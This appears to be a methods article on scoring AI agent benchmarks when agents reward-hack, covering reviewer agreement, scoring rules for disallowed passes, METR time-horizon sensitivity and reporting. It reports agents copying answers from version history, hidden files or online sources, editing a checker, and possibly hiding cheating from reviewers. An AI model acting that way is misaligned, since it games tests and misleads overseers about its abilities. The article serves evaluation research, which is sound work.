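Reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose nobody saved the network traffic, and ten of the 84 passes that A and B both accepted used downloaded answers. The table would still show 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.63, but the score would include ten hacks.

If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated and equally common for legitimate runs and reward hacks, 86.7% agreement would suggest that each reviewer was right about 93% of the time. Reviewers' mistakes are usually correlated, though, which makes that estimate too high. Higher agreement can even be a bad sign if it comes from a crude rule, such as rejecting only passes in which the agent admits to cheating.

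Agreement between reviewers tests whether the criteria work consistently, but the evaluator still needs runs with known answers to estimate how often the verdicts are right.

### What to report

Readers can recalculate every measure in this section from the full table of verdicts, so that is the most important thing to publish. Luo and colleagues could have made the reconstruction unnecessary by printing four numbers. The minimum report for the invented evaluation would look like this:

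| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Full table | Both accept 84, both reject 20, A alone rejects 12, B alone rejects 4 |
| Raw agreement | 104 of 120, or 86.7% (95% interval 79% to 92%) |
| Agreement on each verdict | 91% for accepting, 71% for rejecting |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Kappa 0.63 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.80) |
| Direction of disagreements | A rejected 12 passes that B accepted; B rejected 4 that A accepted |

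The evaluator should state how the runs were chosen. Here the reviewers read every surface pass, so the figures describe the whole set. If they had read only flagged passes, kappa could be quite different, and readers would not know how well the reviewers agree about the unflagged ones.

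## Scoring a success that was disallowed

After reviewers reject a pass, the evaluator still has to decide how to score the run. The evaluator can count it as a failure, leave it as a success, drop it, or repair the task and let the agent try again. The choice hardly matters if a model rarely hacks, but it changed the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold.

### One model, three time horizons

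METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on its Time Horizon 1.1 set of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
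| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The model's rank also depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder, METR had measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Either of the other rules would put GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate far above both Claude models.

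METR's formula helps to explain the spread. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the chance that an agent completes a task, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and β that make the recorded results most likely. To do this it maximises a sum in which each success contributes log *p* and each failure contributes log(1 − *p*), with less weight for tasks that have many close relatives in the set. A hacked run therefore contributes log *p* if METR accepts it, log(1 − *p*) if METR fails it, and nothing if METR drops it.

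Suppose an agent makes 20 runs on two-hour tasks and legitimately passes 16. It also makes 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, of which it legitimately passes four, fails eight and hacks eight. With only two task lengths, the curve goes exactly through both success rates.

| Rule for the eight hacks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5.7 hours |
| Drop | 4 of 12 (33%) | 8 hours |
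| Accept | 12 of 20 (60%) | 38 hours |

If the evaluator accepts the hacks, the agent still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks. The curve then reaches 50% only beyond the data, and small changes in its slope move that point a long way. GPT-5.6 Sol's 270 hours is an extrapolation too, because METR's set contained no task longer than 30 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

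Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated on every attempt at them. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. With so few long tasks left, some of those draws probably contained almost no evidence of where the model starts to fail, which would explain the interval's upper limit of 11,400 hours.

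The interval for the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled, but not for the choice of treatment rule, which can change the estimate far more than the statistical details do. In its note on modelling, METR found that fitting reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower them by about 30%.

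METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model could not fully automate AI research and development and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4, whose estimate of about 13 hours roughly halved when reviewers disallowed the hacks. Smith, in an AI-generated news article, puts the lower figure at 5.7 hours. A twofold difference can still change a model's rank.

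### Each rule answers a different question

Drug trials have a similar problem. A patient in a diabetes trial may need an extra "rescue" drug halfway through, and later blood sugar readings then reflect both drugs. Trialists call this an intercurrent event, which is anything, including death, that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists.

E9(R1), an addendum to ICH's guideline on trial statistics, sets out five strategies for dealing with such events (ICH, 2020). Trialists must choose among them when they define the estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate. The choice depends on the clinical question, and ICH wants the statistical analysis to match it. The table applies the strategies to agents.

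| ICH strategy | Patient who needs a rescue drug | Agent that hacks | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the later reading anyway | Accept the pass | How often does it pass by any means? |
| Composite | Count as a treatment failure | Fail the run | How often does it succeed within the rules? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the reading without the rescue drug | Repair the task and rerun | How often would it succeed without the exploit? |
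| While on treatment | Use readings from before the rescue drug | Score the work it had done before the exploit | Had it already solved the task? |
| Principal stratum | Study patients who would not need rescue on either treatment | Study tasks on which none of the compared models would hack | How well does it do on those tasks? |

Dropping hacked runs is a cruder version of the principal stratum strategy. A principal stratum is defined by what patients would do under either treatment, so it contains the same kind of patient in both groups. Dropping hacked runs removes whichever tasks each model hacked, so the remaining tasks may differ between models. If one model hacked the hardest tasks and another tried them legitimately and failed, those tasks would count against only the second model.

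Evaluators could make more use of the "while on treatment" idea. If the testing software saved the agent's files at each step, they can run the verifier on the last version before the exploit. If that version passes, the agent had already solved the task. If it fails, they learn little, because the agent might still have solved the task honestly if it hadn't used the exploit.

The composite strategy makes more sense in medicine than here. Needing a rescue drug is a sign that the treatment is not working, but an agent may hack a task it could have solved. Agent evaluators can also often rerun the task, while trialists can only estimate what would have happened without the rescue drug.

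According to *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, which summarises the final text, trial reports should also give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each treatment group, and any change to the estimand requires a protocol amendment. The equivalent for agents would be a count of each model's hacks, broken down by task length and by how far into the run they occurred. Task length matters because eight hacks can greatly change a time horizon if they occur on 16-hour tasks, but may barely change it if they are spread across one-hour tasks.

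### What the simple rules get wrong

Scoring a hacked run as a failure keeps every task in the calculation and ensures that a developer gains nothing from a model that hacks. It also suits a company that is choosing an agent and wants to know how often the agent will do the job within the rules.

Counting a disallowed success as a failure can greatly underestimate an agent's ability. In Cursor's audit, failing every run that retrieved a fix would have given Claude Opus 4.8 less than half the score it earned when most routes to the answers were blocked. In Kouremetis and colleagues' hacking challenges, failing the cheated passes cut the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. But agents earned more clean passes when the instructions forbade cheating, so some of the cheating had replaced honest successes.

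On other tasks, scoring the hacks as failures gives a nearly accurate result. In the robot task described earlier, only one of nine attempts succeeded without internet access.

Scoring hacks as failures does not always lower a time horizon, either. In an experiment in METR's note on modelling, replacing Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and extended it toward longer tasks. So scoring a strong model's hacks on very easy tasks as failures can raise its estimated horizon.

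The rule also depends on finding the hacks, because an undetected hack still counts as a success. A model that learns to hide its cheating will score higher without any gain in ability. METR similarly worries that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, it may be because they have learned to evade detection.

Counting hacks as successes credits the agent for a skill the task was not built to measure. An agent that finds the expected answer in a hidden file has shown it can find the file, which might take a person ten minutes, but the time-horizon calculation counts this as success on a 20-hour engineering task. A safety evaluator may still want the time horizon with hacks included as a cautious upper estimate, because missing real ability is the worse mistake in safety work. But an evaluator who wants to measure how well agents find exploits should use separate tasks and time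 people on those.

Dropping hacked runs looks neutral, because the evaluator neither rewards nor punishes them. Whether it is fair depends on when the agent hacks. Suppose an agent can honestly solve a certain task half the time, and compare two habits over ten attempts:

| Habit | Honest passes | Honest failures | Hacks | Score if failed | Score if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries properly, and copies the answer only when stuck | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
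| Copies the answer at once in six attempts, tries properly in the rest | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 50% |

The correct figure is 50% in both rows. Counting the hacks as failures gives that figure for the agent that cheats when stuck, while leaving them out of the count gives it for the agent that cheats regardless. Reading the logs can help to tell which habit a model has. In the hacked runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the first attempt at an exploit typically came more than halfway through. This suggests that many agents do a good deal of work before they cheat, but not that they were all stuck.

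Luo and colleagues published enough counts to try the rules on real runs. The next table gives SWE-Bench Pro scores calculated from their full task lists, with every unearned pass treated as disallowed.

| Model | Accept | Fail | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52 of 70 (74%) | 13 of 70 (19%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 70 (51%) | 32 of 70 (46%) | 32 of 66 (48%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 (100%) | 31 of 104 (30%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
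| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 (92%) | 92 of 104 (88%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |

Fable 5 beats its successor by 23 percentage points if the evaluator accepts every pass, but loses by 27 if the evaluator counts unearned passes as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 100% under the dropping rule because it had no failures, so removing its 73 unearned passes leaves only legitimate ones. That score alone would make it look like a better programmer than GPT-6 Astra, which had almost three times as many legitimate passes. The models' set-ups also differed, so the table is more useful for comparing scoring rules than models.

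### Repairing the task and running it again

A rerun after the repair comes closest to measuring what the agent can do without the exploit, if the repair works and still leaves an honest way to succeed. Luo and colleagues followed three tasks through this process, and each shows a different way a repair can go wrong.

One SWE-Bench Pro task asked the agent to add a feature to Ansible, a tool for managing computers, so that it could pick a usable language setting. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the project's version history, found the official fix and read all of it. To repair the task, the fix had to be removed from the copy of the project that the agent received. Deleting the fix's identifier from the task's settings would have achieved nothing, because the testing software never used that setting. One person and one automated system each made the necessary repair. Afterwards, Claude's original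 command returned an error, and new runs produced legitimate passes.

In the robot task, the three models had found the same description in different online repositories. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so Luo and colleagues blocked all outside network access.

The remaining case, also from SWE-Bench Pro, was the task whose first repair left a readable copy of the withheld test. The original verdict was contested, but the log showed the agent opening the protected fix, so Luo and colleagues had blocked access to the fix as a precaution. After they also removed the leftover copy, two models attempted the task again. One attempt passed legitimately, and none reached the protected material.

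Luo and colleagues use these cases to distinguish "route closure" from "empirical channel closure". A route is closed when replaying the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information. The channel is empirically closed when no fresh attempt reaches that information by any route. Empirical channel closure is established only for the agents, software and number of attempts in the test, so a stronger model might still reach the information.

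A few clean attempts are weak evidence on their own. The leftover copy had caught one attempt in seven. Even if the final test had eight attempts, a leak that easy to find would have escaped all of them about 29% of the time:

(6/7)^8 ≈ 0.29.

It would take about 20 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%, so testers should also search the environment for other copies of the answer, which takes less effort than waiting for an agent to find one.

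Their procedure for accepting a repair has these steps:

1. Make the smallest change that blocks the exploit in the environment the agent uses.
2. Rebuild the task and replay the recorded exploit.
3. Check that the reference solution still gets full credit.
4. Run new attempts, and judge any passes by the original standard.
5. If nobody passes legitimately, report that the task is sealed but not yet validated for reuse.

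New attempts are needed even if the reference solution passes. A pass shows that the verifier still accepts a correct answer, but not that an agent can work one out from what remains in the environment. If every new attempt fails, the models may not be able to do the task, or the repair may have removed something they legitimately needed.

The robot task came close to this problem. Fable 5 tried to install a standard program for reading three-dimensional shapes, but the repair had cut off network access, so it wrote its own and passed. Another model's best attempt placed all 12 parts correctly but made an error in one joint, and its score of about 0.97 still counted as a failure. The repaired task was solvable, but it was harder than the original in a way that had little to do with robots. Preinstalling the standard program would have avoided this.

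A change like that also affects a time horizon. METR generally gives the people it times the same instructions and tools as the agents. If those people could use the internet and the agent in the rerun cannot, the recorded time probably understates how long the repaired task would take a person. The evaluator should time people on the repaired task or make a new estimate before using the result.

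Rerunning only the hacked attempts and keeping the rest can inflate the score. For example, an agent that solves a task half the time and copies the answer when stuck might have five honest passes and five hacks in ten attempts. If only the hacks are rerun, it can expect to pass two or three of them, which raises its score to about 75% because it got a second try each time it was stuck. The evaluator should instead discard all the original attempts at that task and run a full new set on the repaired version, for every model in the comparison.

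Repairing ten tasks would require only 60 new runs per model at METR's six attempts per task, which is a small fraction of a whole evaluation. The long tasks should come first because they affect the horizon most.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

Hacking rates can mislead when models pass different tasks. Luo and colleagues divide the number of hacked tasks by the number the model passed. When a model stops hacking a task it can't solve honestly, the task becomes a failure and drops out of both counts. The rate then falls partly because the most hackable tasks are no longer included.

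Their comparison of two Claude models shows how to check for this. The rate fell from 73.5% for Fable 5 to 11.1% for Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had hacked 24, or 66.7%. The change of tasks therefore explains about 7 points of the 62-point fall, and the rest is a difference between the models on the same tasks.

The adjustment matters more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The hack rate fell from 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol (10 of 78) to zero for GPT-6 Astra (0 of 68), but four of Sol's ten hacks were on tasks that Astra failed. On the 68 tasks both models passed, Sol's rate was 8.8% (6 of 68), so nearly a third of the apparent improvement comes from the difference in which tasks each model passed.

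Matching cannot correct for differences between set-ups. It also leaves out the tasks that only one model passed, so it is a poor way to compare ability. For a capability score, the evaluator should fix the list of tasks in advance and keep all of them in the denominator, including those a model failed.

The same care applies when a tester replaces its tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The difference between that figure and GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours does not by itself show progress, because the tasks changed along with the models. A fair comparison would need GPT-5.6 Sol to attempt the new tasks, with the same rule for scoring disallowed successes applied to every model.

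## Testing and reporting how much rests on contested judgments

The two reviewers in the invented evaluation of 200 runs disagreed about 16 of the 120 surface passes. The evaluator still has to publish a score, and the easiest way to see how much it depends on those 16 runs is to calculate it twice, first counting all 16 as legitimate and then counting all 16 as reward hacks.

| Verdicts on the 16 contested runs | Successes | Score |
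|---|---|---|
| Reject all 16 | 84 | 42% |
| Third reviewer accepts 10 | 94 | 47% |
| Accept all 16 | 100 | 50% |
| No review, verifier's marks only | 120 | 60% |

### Bounds and sampling error

The score will be between 42% and 50% no matter how anyone settles the 16 runs the reviewers disagreed on. This range assumes that the other 184 results are correct, so hacks that both reviewers missed could put the true figure below 42%. The verifier's 60% includes 20 passes that both reviewers rejected, so it is not a reasonable upper bound on legitimate success. It is still worth publishing because it shows how much the review changed the score.

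The score also has ordinary sampling error. If the 200 runs were independent, the 95% interval around 47% would be 40% to 54%, which is 14 points wide, compared with 8 points for the range of verdicts. Extra runs would shrink the sampling interval but not the range of verdicts. With 2,000 runs and the same share contested, the interval would be about 4 points wide, and the range of verdicts would still be 8 points.

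But repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the real interval is wider. In METR's tests, GPT-5 got the same result, pass or fail, on every attempt at about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. If an agent always passes a task, the evaluator learns nothing from another attempt about how it would do on other tasks.

Suppose the 200 runs are five attempts at each of 40 tasks. The agent always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third, and passes the rest half the time. The correlation between two attempts at the same task, ρ, is then about 0.67. With *n* runs and *m* attempts per task, the equivalent number of independent runs is

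*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.67) ≈ 55,

and the interval widens to 34% to 60%.

The evaluator can get a suitable interval by averaging the scores for each task and treating the 40 averages as the data. Cole and colleagues do this for OWE-Bench. When they resampled individual attempts as well as tasks, the intervals changed by at most 0.3 points, because scores varied far more between tasks than between attempts.

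The wide interval is right for a claim about other tasks of the same kind. If the claim is only about these 40 tasks, the differences between them are not a source of error, so the interval is about 4 points either way. The range of verdicts is then as wide as the sampling interval.

### Tipping points

Suppose a rival model succeeded on 90 of the same 200 tasks (45%), with no contested runs. The first model has 84 undisputed successes, so it leads only if at least seven of its 16 contested runs count as legitimate. With six, the models tie. Statisticians use the same method, called tipping-point analysis, in clinical trials when some patients' outcomes are missing. They calculate how poor the missing outcomes would have to be for the drug's benefit to disappear.

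The third reviewer accepted ten of the 16, three more than the model needs, but the reviewers' reasons may show that most of those ten depend on the same question. Suppose nine of them used a public library, and the rules didn't mention libraries. If the task authors decide that libraries were not allowed, all nine stop counting as successes, the score falls to 42.5%, and the rival leads. The evaluator should therefore report which questions could change the ranking, as well as how many runs would have to be rejected to change it.

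The rival will usually have contested runs too. Suppose its 90 successes consist of 86 undisputed ones and four of eight contested ones. Comparing each model's worst case with the other's best gives a range from 84 against the rival's 94 to 100 against its 86. That range is too wide if the same rule applies to both models. If every contested run depended on whether libraries are allowed, only two results would be possible: 100 against 94 with libraries allowed, and 84 against 86 without them.

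A tipping point shows whether the verdicts could reverse the ranking on these runs. The ranking could still change on new tasks because of sampling error, and a lead of two points over 40 tasks is too small to rule that out. Comparing the models task by task makes better use of the data than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. On OWE-Bench, the intervals for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap, but the task-by-task comparison puts Fable's lead at 3.7 to 17.1 points.

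### Weighting runs by probability

Reviewers often think one verdict on a contested run is more likely to be right, but bounds leave this information out. The evaluator can include it by counting each run as a fraction of a success equal to the probability that the run was legitimate.

Suppose the disputes over the seven contested runs that don't involve libraries are about facts. In four runs, the agent saw part of the answer before it had a working solution, and reviewers put the chance that it would have succeeded anyway at 20%. In the other three, part of the log is missing, and reviewers put the chance that the success was legitimate at 40%. These runs add 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2 expected successes, which brings the total to 86.

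Weighting by probability works less well for the nine library runs. If the evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the task authors would allow libraries, the runs add 5.4 expected successes, for a total of 91.4, or 45.7%. That puts the model just ahead of its rival. But neither possible ruling produces that score. The expected total is 95 successes (47.5%) if the authors allow libraries and 86 (43%) if they forbid them. It is better to weight disputes about facts and to publish separate results for each reading of a disputed rule.

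Probabilities estimated from runs with known answers can be wrong for the runs being evaluated. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that using the shares of the judge's accepted and rejected runs that were really legitimate as weights fails when legitimate work is more common in one set of runs than in the other.

For example, take a judge that accepts 90% of legitimate passes and rejects 80% of unearned ones. In a test set split equally between the two kinds, 82% of the passes it accepts are legitimate, as are 11% of those it rejects. Now suppose that 90% of the passes in the real evaluation are legitimate. The judge accepts 83% of them, and the weights from the test set give

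0.83 × 0.82 + 0.17 × 0.11 ≈ 70%.

The estimate is 20 points too low, even though the judge's accuracy has not changed. This mistake is easy to make because test sets for judges tend to contain many hacks, which evaluators need as examples.

### Correcting the total for errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 that avoids this problem. They designed it for medical screening, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two error rates. Here, sensitivity (*q*₁) is the share of legitimate passes that reviewers accept, and specificity (*q*₀) is the share of unearned passes that they reject. If θ is the true share of legitimate passes, the share that reviewers accept is

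*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

The first term is the legitimate passes they rightly accept, and the second is the unearned passes they miss. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

For the judge in the last example, this gives (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 90%, the correct answer.

Now apply it to the 200-run evaluation, where reviewers finally accepted 94 of 120 passes, or 78.3%. Suppose that on known cases they had accepted 98 of 100 legitimate passes and rejected 30 of 40 unearned ones. Then

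θ = (0.783 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.98 − 1) = 73%,

or about 88 of the 120. The formula implies that about eight of the 94 accepted passes were unearned and that reviewers wrongly rejected about two legitimate ones. The score falls from 47% to 44%, though nobody knows which verdicts were wrong. The error rates are uncertain too, because they come from only 140 known cases. That alone gives the corrected score an interval of about 40% to 47%.

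The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires it to be nonzero, but small values still magnify any error in the inputs. The formula can also return impossible answers. If reviewers accept 20% of passes but were expected to wrongly accept 25% of unearned ones, the estimated share of legitimate passes is negative.

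The correction assumes that the error rates from the known cases also hold for the real runs. If the known cases are planted hacks that are easy to spot, reviewers miss more real hacks than the formula allows for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, makes a similar assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two review comments made a similar point, and measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper calls it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the same rates apply to human-human pairs.

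Correcting for reviewer error is riskier when comparing models, because reviewers may catch one model's hacks more often than another's. Suppose two models each have 100 surface passes, of which 70 are legitimate. Reviewers accept 98% of the legitimate passes from both, but they catch 90% of Model A's hacks and only 60% of Model B's, because Model B's are better hidden. They therefore accept about 72 passes from A and 81 from B. If the evaluator corrects both totals using the average detection rate of 75%, the estimates of legitimate passes become 64 for A and 76 for B. The correction widens the gap from 9 points to 12, although the true gap is zero.

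*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's uncorrected score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's.

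A safer method is to have experts closely re-read a random sample of each model's own runs, measure how far their verdicts differ on average from the original ones, and adjust that model's total by the difference. A version of this was usually the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. On the biology questions it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. When the judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim and warns against choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate.

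Sometimes the experts' sample is enough without a model judge. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human verdicts to correct a model judge with using them to estimate the score directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on the direct estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, so better judges may do so.

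### How a few verdicts can multiply a time horizon

In the 200-run evaluation, changing the verdict on any one run changes the score by half a percentage point. A time horizon can be much more sensitive to a single verdict. Suppose an agent passes 32 of 40 runs on two-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it has six clean passes, eight contested passes and six failures.

METR's formula for the chance of success on a task of length *t* can be written with log-odds, where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve:

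ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(ln *h* − ln *t*).

Two task lengths give two equations, enough to find both unknowns exactly. If the evaluator counts the contested runs as failures, the success rates are 80% and 30%:

- Two-hour tasks: ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 = β(ln *h* − ln 2)
- 16-hour tasks: ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.847 = β(ln *h* − ln 16)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *h* and leaves 2.234 = β ln 8, so β is 1.07. The first equation then gives ln(*h* / 2) = 1.386 / 1.07 = 1.29, so *h* is 7.3 hours.

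If the evaluator drops the contested runs, the agent has passed six of 12 long runs, or 50%, so the horizon is 16 hours.

If the evaluator accepts them, the success rate on long tasks is 14 of 20, or 70%, and its log-odds are +0.847. The subtraction now gives only 0.539 = β ln 8, so β is 0.26. Then ln(*h* / 2) = 1.386 / 0.26 = 5.35, and *h* is about 420 hours.

The result for each number of accepted runs shows where the jump comes from.

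| Contested runs accepted | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7.3 hours |
| 2 | 40% | 10 hours |
| 4 | 50% | 16 hours |
| 6 | 60% | 38 hours |
| 7 | 65% | 86 hours |
| 8 | 70% | 420 hours |

Accepting the first contested run adds about one hour to the horizon, and accepting the last adds more than 330 hours. Once the agent passes more than half of the long runs, the horizon is again an extrapolation, and it grows faster as the curve flattens. If the eight contested runs had instead been among the passes on two-hour tasks, and the agent had passed six of the 20 long runs, rejecting the contested runs would have lowered the horizon only from 7.3 hours to 3.9.

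The 80% horizon is two hours in every row because the curve always passes through the agent's 80% success rate on two-hour tasks. With more task lengths, the horizon would move a little, sometimes in the wrong direction. METR (2026) explains that its two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Even so, an evaluator whose contested runs are all on the longest tasks should probably report both horizons.

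### METR's modelling choices for comparison

In its March 2026 note on modelling, METR measured the effect of other choices in the analysis. Many of the tests focus on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in how METR fitted the curve | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
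| Treat tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 11 minutes |

The last result came mostly from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. METR thought the scores were legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks. A few long tasks can evidently change a time horizon a lot, even when nobody disputes that the scores are legitimate.

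Excluding the public tasks and adjusting for errors in task length lowers the estimate to about 5 hours 20 minutes. That is near the bottom of the model's sampling interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR similarly found that reasonable choices generally kept estimates within its intervals, and it considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. None of these choices changes a horizon nearly as much as the treatment rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's.

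One of METR's alternative curves, which uses the same steepness for every model, would greatly reduce the problem. It also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the other curves METR tried. If the steepness in the invented example is fixed at 1.07, accepting all eight contested runs gives a horizon of about 16 hours instead of 420. However, the curve then fits the results less well, predicting 90% success on the two-hour tasks, where the agent achieved 80%. An evaluator could include this curve among the planned sensitivity analyses.

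Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned how the horizon uses human time. The paper re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking about two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

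*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors that affect all models alike mostly cancel out of a trend, but contested verdicts may not, because some models have many more of them than others.

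### What to publish

A good report lets readers follow each run from the verifier's mark to the final score and then substitute their own verdicts. A report on the invented evaluation might look like this, with the library runs as described above.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| From runs to verdicts | 200 runs: 80 failed and 120 passed the verifier. Both reviewers accepted 84 passes, both rejected 20, and they split on 16. A third reviewer accepted 10 of the 16. |
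| Headline and treatment rule | 47% (94 of 200), with disallowed successes counted as failures. Interval for similar tasks: 34% to 60%. |
| Other verdicts | 42% with all contested runs rejected, 50% with all accepted, 60% by the verifier alone. |
| Other treatment rule | 54% (94 of 174) with disallowed successes dropped. |
| Tipping point | The model leads its rival, at 45%, if at least 7 of the 16 contested runs count. It trails if the rules forbid libraries, unless the other seven all count. |
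| Agreement | 86.7%, kappa 0.63. Reviewer A alone rejected 12 passes and Reviewer B alone rejected 4. |
| Contested runs | A list of all 16, with the evidence and the question in dispute. |

A comparison of models should report the flow separately for each model, so that readers can tell whether the contested runs are spread evenly or all belong to the winning model.

The list of contested runs is the part evaluators are most likely to leave out. An entry need not be long:

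| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Task 31, attempt 4 |
| Where to look | Step 212 of the log |
| What happened | The agent installed a public route-planning library and called it for the main calculation |
| Question in dispute | Whether the task allows libraries |
| Votes | A rejected; B accepted; third reviewer accepted |
| Same question in | Eight other runs, listed by number |

OWE-Bench is a useful model for reporting contested judgments. Cole and colleagues left eleven borderline cases out of their count of attempted exploits, including one kind in which an agent ran its own measurements through an edited copy of a checker. They released these cases with the run identifiers, the step numbers and the items they judged to be allowed. They also released the original scores of the eight runs they set to zero, so readers can reverse those decisions.

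Without opening the logs, readers can calculate the largest effect the eleven cases could have on the scores. Each model's score is an average over 208 equally weighted runs, so one run is worth at most 0.48 points. If all eleven runs belonged to one model and had perfect scores, setting them to zero would lower its score by 5.3 points. Claude Fable 5.2 would still be first, since it leads by 10.4 points. The next three models are within 3 points of each other, so their order could change. Anyone can use the released identifiers to check whether it does.

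Cole and colleagues also show how a disputed definition affects their count of exploits. Leaving out the ten runs in which agents submitted stored public examples lowers the count from 38 to 28. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest rate of attempted exploits when those runs are included, but a model called Beam has the most attempts when they are left out, with nine to Argon's eight. The leaderboard doesn't change, because the eight scores set to zero were worth at most 0.13 points to any model.

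Publishing full logs can spoil a test, because later models may train on the answers. Most of METR's tasks are private for this reason. An evaluator with private tasks can publish the short entries with the solutions removed and let an independent auditor read the full logs.

### When to give a range or no headline

A single headline score is reasonable if no defensible verdicts would change the ranking or decision readers base on it. If a rival scored 30% in the 200-run evaluation, it would be enough to report "47%, or 42% to 50% depending on contested runs".

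Because a rival scores 45%, the report should lead with the model's range of 42% to 50% and say that whether the model is ahead depends mainly on whether the tasks allow libraries. Headlining 47% and putting the range in an appendix would give most readers a ranking that the evidence doesn't support.

Sometimes no estimate is reliable enough to be the headline result. In the two-length example, the 420-hour estimate comes from the curve's shape, and nobody has tested the agent on a task longer than 16 hours. The evaluator could report that the estimate is at least 7.3 hours under every rule and that the tasks are too short to show how much higher it might be. Missing evidence is another good reason to withhold a score, for example if nobody saved the network traffic from tasks whose answers are online.

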